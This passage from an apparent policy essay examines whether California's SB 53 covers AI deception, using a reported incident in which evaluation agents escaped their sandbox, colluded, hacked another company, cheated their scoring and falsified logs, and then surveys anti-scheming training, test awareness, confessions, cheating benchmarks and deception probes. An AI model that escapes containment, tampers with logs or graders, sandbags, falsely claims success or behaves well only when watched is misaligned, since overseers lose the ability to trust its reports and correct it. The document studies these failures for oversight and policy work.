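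Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed report could show attackers a company's weaknesses. But outsiders can't check whether a developer has reported an incident, so they can't easily tell whether the law is working.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no civil penalty under the law if they don't.

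### The wording of the deception clause

The clause requires a developer to report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This duty applies only if the deception occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a manner that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 doesn't define deceptive techniques. Under Park and colleagues' definition, an investigator could look for a pattern of behaviour that left the developer with false beliefs, without deciding what the model intended. But the clause refers to a model using the techniques *to* subvert controls, which suggests a purpose. A court could interpret that objectively, much as the European Commission interprets "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Or it could ask what the model was trying to do, and the state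 would then need a kind of evidence that researchers find hard to produce.

The exception for evaluations is sensible because researchers often test whether a model will deceive them when given the opportunity. If every deception in these tests counted as a critical safety incident, the companies that do the most research on deception would have to file the most reports.

### Testing the clause on the Hugging Face incident

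In July 2026, models under internal evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Later that month, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the legal research institute LawAI, examined whether OpenAI had to report this. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the three categories that require harm didn't apply. They found it unclear whether the one remaining category, the deception clause, covered the incident.

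There was some evidence of deception even then. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means of solving the task. Bypassing restrictions isn't necessarily deceptive. It depended on whether the models had tried to hide what they did, which the public didn't know in July.

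Commentators disagreed more sharply about the evaluation exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly and concluded that the incident arguably fell outside it. They reasoned that OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure how well models could hack and, as far as they knew, hadn't designed or planned for an attack on a real company.

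The statute supports Arnold and Llerena. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. A hacking test isn't necessarily designed to elicit that. The exception also applies only to the deception clause. If a model escaped from an evaluation and someone died as a result, the developer would still have to report it as a loss of control.

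KQED's reading has some merit, because a test of hacking ability involves asking a model to defeat security controls, and what happened could be seen as more of the same behaviour. But OpenAI had asked the models to attack targets inside the exercise and meant the controls around the exercise to stay in place. The broad reading would also exempt many of the most informative incidents, since developers often test their strongest models in evaluations first.

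The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They noted that most improvements in AI capabilities make the potential consequences of agents' actions more serious, so greater hacking ability alone might not be enough to satisfy the condition.

It is also unclear what baseline the increase in risk should be measured against. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe involving its model at 1 in 10,000 a year, then raises the estimate to 1 in 1,000 after an incident. The estimated risk is ten times higher, but a catastrophe is still unlikely. Lawyers could disagree about whether the increase is material, and neither side could show that the original estimate was accurate.

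People who know the incident well disagree about how much it indicates about future risk. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent failures of this kind on faulty test environments and says long-established cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. In his view, these incidents don't show models outsmarting the people in charge of them.

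Even if Thallam is right, the legal question remains open because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what may follow from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so careless containment can be part of the risk. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers didn't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

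SB 53 also covers only incidents involving a frontier model. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used to train the internal model mainly responsible, so the public can't tell whether that model passed the 10²⁶ threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, was also involved.

### What investigators found out later

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) changed the known facts on 26 August. It reports the findings of two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who had spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

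About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had tried to keep separate, had used a shared message board to help each other cheat on the evaluation. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the report, wrote that agents had worked for several days on ways to trick the scoring system into accepting cheated answers, including attempts to tamper with logs. Some of the attempts succeeded. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

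This is much stronger evidence of deception. An agent that reaches an answer by a forbidden route may only be disobedient, but one that falsifies the record of how it got there misleads anyone who trusts the record. OpenAI could still argue that the agents wanted a better score and were not trying to escape oversight. That may be a fair description of their aim, but OpenAI relied partly on the scoring system and the logs to know what the agents had done, so tampering with them would mislead OpenAI whatever the motive.

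The findings also help with the condition about catastrophic risk, because the clause concerns the manner of the deception. Before August, the alarming part of the story was the intrusion, which might have shown greater danger even without any deception. Falsified logs are worrying because a developer uses its logs to decide whether a model is safe to run. If agents can alter them, the developer may also miss the next incident.

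Together, these facts make coverage plausible but not certain. A cautious company might well have reported. OpenAI could reply that tampering with the records of one evaluation is only remotely connected to an event that kills 50 people, and the statute gives a court little help in deciding how close the connection must be.

### Whether OpenAI reported it to California

OpenAI told the public about its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general models.

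There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. OpenAI could have reported it voluntarily, but the report would have been confidential.

Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings about the logs. The office later told Pho that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it leaves open whether falsified logs count as deceptive techniques. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

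Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The first annual summary may show how many reports the state has reviewed, but it can't account for incidents that companies failed to notice.

### A developer that looks less finds less

Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A report is meant to give the state information, but the developer needs much of that information to know whether it must report. Under the deception clause, the developer has to know that its model was deceptive and that the deception showed greater catastrophic risk. To find out, it needs logs that the model hasn't altered, a way to spot suspicious behaviour among huge numbers of agent runs, and people with time to read the transcripts.

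SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents and manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. They face a penalty if they don't follow it, but the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring. If a company's framework promises a review of only a small sample of its agents' activity, the company can meet that commitment by reviewing just that sample.

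Suppose two developers each have 100 reportable deceptions a year in their internal records. One checks every record with a monitor that catches 60% of deceptions, so it finds 60. The other uses the same monitor on 5% of its records and finds about three. Both report everything they find within 15 days. The second developer's reports make it look 20 times safer, and it has spent less on monitoring and lawyers.

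The incentive continues after an engineer notices something odd. If the company investigates further and concludes that the model deceived it, the 15-day deadline may start. If it records the episode as a bug and moves on, it may never "discover" a critical safety incident. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers are busy and a vague bug report is quicker to write than an analysis of deception.

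The events of 2026 suggest that developers miss many incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers searched for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. They found these because they started looking, not because their legal duty to report had changed.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. As an outside victim, Hugging Face had its own reasons to look for intruders and its own logs to examine. If a model deceives only its developer, for example by deliberately failing a safety test, there is no outside victim to notice the deception.

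SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and members of the public can report incidents to the state. Such reports could prevent a manager from hiding a known problem, but employees can't report a deception that nobody in the company has found.

### Triggers that don't depend on deception

One fix is to base the duty on events that are easier to observe. After the governor asked for proposals in September, LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* recommended that developers report whenever a model circumvents their controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. They would also have to report theft of unreleased model weights and disruption of critical infrastructure. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident without first deciding whether its agents were deceptive or how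 much catastrophic risk had increased.

LawAI would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the individual model, so nobody would have to establish whether a particular model used 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they believe matters to public safety. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories without waiting for the Legislature.

The drawback is a larger number of reports, many of them about trivial events. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 an agent gets around some control. The company would file about 3,650 reports a year. Most might concern agents that ignored a time limit or opened a forbidden folder. Officials could miss the serious case among them, and engineers could spend time on forms instead of repairs.

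According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A state could similarly ask for prompt notice of an intrusion into another company and a periodic summary of minor cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with the response to an incident.

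The EU's reporting duty is already broader than California's, at least as the European Commission reads it. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that property here appears to mean physical objects, which the agents didn't damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

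That is a better result than California's, and nobody had to prove deception to get it. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Herbosch notes that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of software packages. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. And a reporting duty triggered by cybersecurity breaches can still miss a model that misleads its developer without attacking anyone.

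### A duty to look

To address wilful blindness, LawAI proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This is probably its most useful proposal for dealing with deception, because it makes it harder for a company to benefit from not checking. A company with no working monitor could be in breach even if it had no incidents to report.

The word "reasonable" is difficult to apply. An inspector can easily check whether a company keeps logs, protects them from alteration by its agents and assigns people to review alerts. Deciding what share of deceptive behaviour a monitor should catch is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of deceptive episodes to compare the monitor's results with. A modest duty could therefore start with ordinary record-keeping, but a strict one would need technical research to define what it requires.

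Periodic reports would reduce the dependence on individual incidents. Under LawAI's proposal, large developers would report every quarter on catastrophic risks, including those from internal models, and send an update within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level last reported. Developers now have to summarise only the assessments they choose to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules backfire unless they set minimum requirements, because a company can reduce what it must disclose by assessing its models less thoroughly.

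Regular reports also have drawbacks. Companies can fill them with the same reassuring paragraphs each quarter, and officials need enough expertise to notice when something important is missing. But the reports could at least show the state what monitoring each company does before something goes wrong. They also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a product launch, an advantage that Arnold and Llerena credit to METR and other evaluators.

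### Powers to investigate

The August investigation happened because OpenAI allowed it. According to Pho, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also set the period they could study, which left out irregular activity it had detected in May. The researchers still learned a good deal, and they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had made no further redactions important to their conclusions. But the public still doesn't know what OpenAI knew in the weeks before the attack.

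LawAI's proposal would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony and direct a developer to investigate specific questions. The office could also examine the developer's systems with outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. With these powers, the state could start with a short report of a suspicious event and find out afterwards whether the model had been deceptive, which is a more practical order than the one in SB 53.

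Investigative powers would be expensive to use well. The state would need people who can read agent transcripts, and many of those people work for AI companies. Investigators would also handle trade secrets and details of security weaknesses, so a leak could cause harm. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that even the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a report. GovAI considers thorough investigations essential for understanding why AI systems misbehave.

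### OpenAI, Wiener and Newsom

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

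OpenAI's proposal addresses the most important gap, since it would require developers to monitor their models. But it is based so closely on the Hugging Face incident that it wouldn't cover a model that falsified the results of its own safety tests without touching anyone else's systems. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected a commercial motive, because stricter rules could hinder competitors and help OpenAI keep its lead. That may be true, but a monitoring duty could be worthwhile even if it benefits OpenAI.

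State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but didn't regard the work as finished. By September he was putting more emphasis on the loss of SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener told Pho he believed that bill would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated.

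The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed by Newsom on 18 September, started that process without changing the law. It asked state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the ones developers had recently reported. The agencies also had to consider independent checks inside AI companies and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) observed in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

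The agencies released their recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for broader incident reporting and for independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing during training could matter more for deception than a new definition, because someone other than the developer would be looking for it.

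The federal government may create its own reporting system. Hoefer wrote that the White House's AI task force had put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a federal process for developers to report incidents. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

On 1 December, Newsom said that four state lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for them. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than Newsom to call any special session to pass the bills. Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, along with independent verification and the power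 to shut systems down.

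## Training models not to deceive: the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment

A duty to report deception takes effect only after a model has deceived someone and the developer has noticed. Developers can also try to train models not to deceive. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research announced that one such training method had reduced covert behaviour in two models about thirtyfold. No law required the experiment, and its result is probably the best evidence that technical work can make progress by itself. But the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from greater honesty and how much from the models recognising that they were being tested.

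### Rules that the model learns to apply

The method, deliberative alignment, starts with a written set of rules. The developer trains the model to recall these rules and apply them in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. First the model imitates examples of reasoning that applies the rules well. Then it practises on new tasks, and a grader that can see the rules rewards it for following them.

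OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a shortened version of the rules. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception, whether direct or indirect. The model must also report any violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse to act if it can't comply. No appeal to the greater good can override these rules.

OpenAI worried that penalising a model whenever a grader catches it deceiving might teach it to avoid getting caught. OpenAI hoped that a model that reasons from a principle would also apply that principle in situations not covered in training.

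### What the researchers measured

Scheming is hard to measure directly because it involves a hidden aim. The researchers instead counted covert actions, which they defined as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". A model can take a covert action without any long-term plan, for example by claiming to have finished a job it gave up on.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) explains that the training used only a narrow set of situations, in which the model could gain by secretly breaking a rule. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations spanning more than 180 environments. These covered other kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage and sandbagging, and other settings, such as software engineering and corporate work.

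In one test, an agent recorded measurements that exceeded a permitted limit, and the researchers checked whether it falsified the log to avoid a penalty. In another, the agent got an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have completed it. The researchers did not tell the models to deceive, but some tests pushed them hard towards a goal that deception would serve.

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
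|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell sharply, even though the tests differed greatly from the training. A model that had only memorised the right response to a few situations would probably have done worse. But some serious failures remained. Models sometimes ignored the rules, or considered them and took the covert action anyway. In very rare cases, they invented principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

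The improvement was also much smaller on a test closer to everyday use. OpenAI has an internal set of conversations that represent what people ask ChatGPT, including prompts that might lead a model to falsely claim it had improved a user's code. The training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measures deception differently on this test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, and it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. Still, the 14.2% is more relevant than the 0.4% to a consumer who uses a chatbot for work.

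### A planted goal and further training

Apollo and OpenAI also tested whether the method would work on a model that already had a harmful aim. They trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor. For realism, they called the successor GPT-5, though the copy never had access to the real GPT-5. The copy also became much more likely to take covert actions unrelated to sabotage. The anti-scheming training then suppressed most of the bad behaviour, but testers who probed harder still found cases where the model broke the rules to serve its hidden goal.

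This test was easier than the problem it represented, because the researchers didn't make the model resist the training. A model that knew the purpose of the training might behave as the researchers wanted only until the training ended.

The effect of this training can also weaken. When the researchers trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. A regulator who approved a model based on its test results would therefore need to know about any later training.

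### Why fewer covert actions may not mean more honesty

A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo describes a case in which researchers asked o3 to grade a record of its own sandbagging and told it that it would not be released if the sandbagging were discovered. Sometimes o3 graded the record honestly only because it correctly inferred that the situation was a test of its alignment. In rare cases it accepted the claim that nobody could read its reasoning and deliberately gave the wrong grade.

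To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour in general, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they inserted them. This is good evidence of cause and effect because only the reasoning changed.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the thirtyfold improvement came from the models recognising tests, but the figures in the table allow a rough check. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of cases. If it hadn't recognised the test, it might have acted covertly in all of them. Its rate would then have been about 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still well below the original 13%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. If the models always mentioned it when they recognised a test, some of the improvement must be real, although for o4-mini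 it could be rather small.

However, models don't always say when they recognise a test, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness as only a lower bound. Figures on newer models suggest that the gap between recognising a test and saying so can be large. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

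Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect a test, so the 45.5% doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 had the test in mind while it worked. But a developer who looked only at what the models wrote would have concluded that the newer one was less aware of being tested, when it was probably more aware. If o3 and o4-mini also recognised many tests without saying so, the rough check above is far too generous.

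Apollo concluded that the method, as studied, would not be sufficient for future models. It also noted reasons for less alarm: the models often guessed wrong about the purpose of a test, sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed right, and showed no sign of pursuing harmful long-term aims of their own.

### What happened in later models

Test awareness also grew without any anti-scheming training. In a stretch of o3's original training that aimed only to make it more capable, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo returned to this stretch in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) and found that newer training runs had a similar effect.

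The researchers use "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone outside the task might score or monitor the model, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. In one example, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway, realized that somebody could see if it did, and decided to obey. It followed its instructions, but for a reason that would disappear if it thought nobody was watching.

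Later training had uneven effects. In the log falsification test, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of the capability training to 0.7% in the released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Either the model had learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. But in one of the sandbagging tests, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

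In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about one in 10,000 sampled internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and three in 10,000 ChatGPT replies. These low rates could be a bad sign. If a model behaves well in tests because its reasoning takes into account who is watching, and this seldom happens in ordinary use, the tests will make the model look better than it is.

Apollo has continued to test new models before their release. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo's summary of its findings, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen as of May 2026. In July, Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. A study it published that month found that the training used for commercial models makes them more inclined to seek whatever they think a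 grader will reward. Visible misbehaviour was falling, but Apollo said this might not mean the models were becoming aligned.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that the obvious response, penalising any reasoning about tests and graders, could teach a model to hide such reasoning. OpenAI had already urged developers in 2025 to keep chains of thought readable until they had something better. A badly designed law could do harm here. If it penalised companies whose models wrote about deceiving people, it would give them a reason to train away the most useful evidence they have.

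### Confessions

OpenAI's second method is meant to get a model to admit when it has misbehaved. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. After each answer, the developer can ask for a separate report in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

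During training, one grader scores the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and another scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the answer's score. The OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and still keep what it earned by misbehaving.

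In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which might fool a careless grader. In its confession, it admits that it didn't meet the requirement.

OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of its answers. That figure is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it broke an instruction. If it broke one in half of its answers, it confessed to about 91% of the violations. If it broke one in a tenth of its answers, it confessed to about 56%.

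In a further experiment, which produced the most encouraging result, the researchers deliberately scored both the model's answers and its confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, apparently because telling the truth was the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession.

Most of the failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or when the model hadn't detected its mistake and so couldn't confess it. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and points out that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

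These tests couldn't settle the harder question of whether a model with aims of its own would confess fully. During training, nothing the model confesses reduces its reward, but once it is in use, its developer will want to act on its confessions, perhaps by retraining or withdrawing it. A model with its own aims that understood this would have a reason to leave something out. Confessions are therefore more promising for detecting shortcuts and false claims of success than for detecting scheming.

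Confessions could still be very useful to a company with a legal duty to report incidents. A company that runs a million agent tasks a day can't have people read them all, but it could ask for a confession after each task and investigate the most serious ones. However, SB 53 gives the company little reason to ask, since it might have to report what it finds.

### From less than 1% to more than 60%

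OpenAI and Apollo published their method, so other developers could have tried something similar, but more than a year later their results varied widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs.

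*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, so rates can differ greatly even within one company.

Cheating is related to deception but is not the same thing. Gray Swan considers an agent to be cheating if it tampers with the scoring system, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a storage area used by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report. Deleting the file would have been cheating even if the agent had announced it. Failing to report it is closer to deception, because it could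 leave people believing that the job had gone well.

Cheating and deception often occur together. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Learning to cheat may also lead models to misbehave in other, more serious ways. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, mentions an Anthropic study from August that found this in models that had learned to cheat in training.

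Gray Swan's results show that a low rate of cheating is achievable. They don't show that the companies with high rates ignored a method that would have worked for them, or that deliberative alignment explains why OpenAI did well. Outsiders don't know exactly how each company trained its models, and those with high rates may have had different priorities or less time. Agents may also cheat less when they recognise a test, so the results may understate cheating by the models that are best at recognising tests. But a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for the state of the science alone to explain, and some companies are selling agents that cheat far more often than the best available ones.

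### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Someone who thinks technical work is enough could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the company cancelled the release because of its own safety tests. The model was more capable than its predecessors but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

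OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. The company's tests found the deception before release, and it dropped the product as a result. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan didn't measure the same failings, but these events at least fit the view that a developer can find and fix a problem without a regulator.

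OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. A programmer who pays for an agent will be annoyed to find that it lied about testing the code. The incentive to prevent deception is much weaker when the deception pleases the customer, as flattery does, or keeps a lonely user talking, and weaker still when nobody outside the company would ever notice. Zeff describes the cancellation as rare for a major AI developer, so it is a poor guide to what the others will do.

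### Whether any law required it

No law clearly obliged OpenAI to cancel the release. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it can make a large developer's own standard binding once the standard is part of the company's published safety framework. But the law addresses catastrophic risk, and the failings that Zeff reported are more ordinary. An agent that falsely says it has tested some code may waste an afternoon of its user's time.

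OpenAI published a framework of this kind in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the requirements of California and the EU. OpenAI's announcement of the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says some of the company's internal practices go further than the law requires. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. Jain was referring to the company's own standards, not a legal limit. Even if the framework covers the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, OpenAI wrote it and could have made it less strict.

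US consumer law and the EU's ban on deceptive techniques would have been even less likely to stop the release, because US consumer law mostly covers a company's claims and the EU ban has a high threshold for harm. A competitor could probably have legally released a model as unreliable as GPT-6.1 Astra, as long as it was careful about what it promised.

OpenAI seems to want something firmer, at least for training. On the day the cancellation became public, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The passage does not say who should require it. OpenAI has also said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support".

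### Turning a test into a legal duty

Methods exist that reduce deception, but some companies sell models that cheat a great deal, and nothing clearly obliges them to improve. One apparent solution is a law requiring every developer to do what the best ones do. A legislature could, for example, limit covert actions to 1% of cases on an approved set of tests.

But companies would train their models to pass the approved tests. If those tests had been the 26 that OpenAI and Apollo used, o3 and o4-mini would have passed comfortably after their training, with rates of 0.4% and 0.3%. Yet the same training left deception at 14.2% in OpenAI's more realistic conversations. A company that trained directly on the approved tests could lower its score further without necessarily making the model more honest with its users. Chen and colleagues describe the general danger as a kind of natural selection,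 in which each countermeasure removes the deception that is easy to catch and leaves the rest.

This is a good objection to a fixed pass mark, but it applies to voluntary tests too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that when developers catch misbehaviour in real use, they turn it into new tests and then try to improve their scores. A developer with no legal duties can fool itself in the same way. A legal limit gives developers a stronger reason to optimise for the score, since a failed test would keep the product off the market. It would probably also slow the replacement of tests that have stopped working.

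Private tests would help. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret so that they don't end up in training data. Secrecy is harder for a regulator, because a company facing a fine will want to see the test it failed. Like an exam board, the regulator could keep each set of questions secret until it has used them, then publish them and write new ones. This would cost much less than training the models.

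A legislature could also regulate the testing process without setting a passing score. It could require developers to test for deception before release, keep some tests out of training, repeat them after any substantial further training, and publish the results along with how often the model appeared to recognise a test. A developer that released a model with poor results would have to explain why. Inspectors could check most of this from records, and companies could comply with existing methods.

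Such a duty would have changed little for OpenAI in September, because it already ran the tests and acted on the results. It would matter more for a company whose agents cheat on half their tasks, because customers would find out before buying. It would help much less with a model that silently recognises tests, even if the questions are kept secret.

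## Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain signs that it is lying even if it never writes that it is, and researchers build probes to detect those signs. With a reliable probe, a developer could monitor for deception without trusting what the model writes. A court might also learn whether the model internally represented a statement as false when it made it.

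### How a linear probe works

For every token a language model reads or writes, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Researchers find the weights using examples of honest and deceptive text. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a common procedure. Researchers put short factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive, and record the model's activity each time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. If each list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the weights give the direction from the honest points towards the deceptive ones.

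Suppose a model produced only two numbers per token, and the method gave weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A token with activity values of 1.5 and 0.5 would get a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the usual formula converts to a score of 0.82. A token with values of 0.5 and 1 would get a total of −1 and a score of 0.27.

A score of 0.82 doesn't mean the answer has an 82% chance of being deceptive, because the probe may have learned from examples of which half were deceptive, and the share in real use is usually far lower. Researchers therefore run the probe on ordinary chatbot answers and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. They then average the scores of a new answer's tokens and flag the answer if the average is above the threshold.

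### An early success and a calibration error

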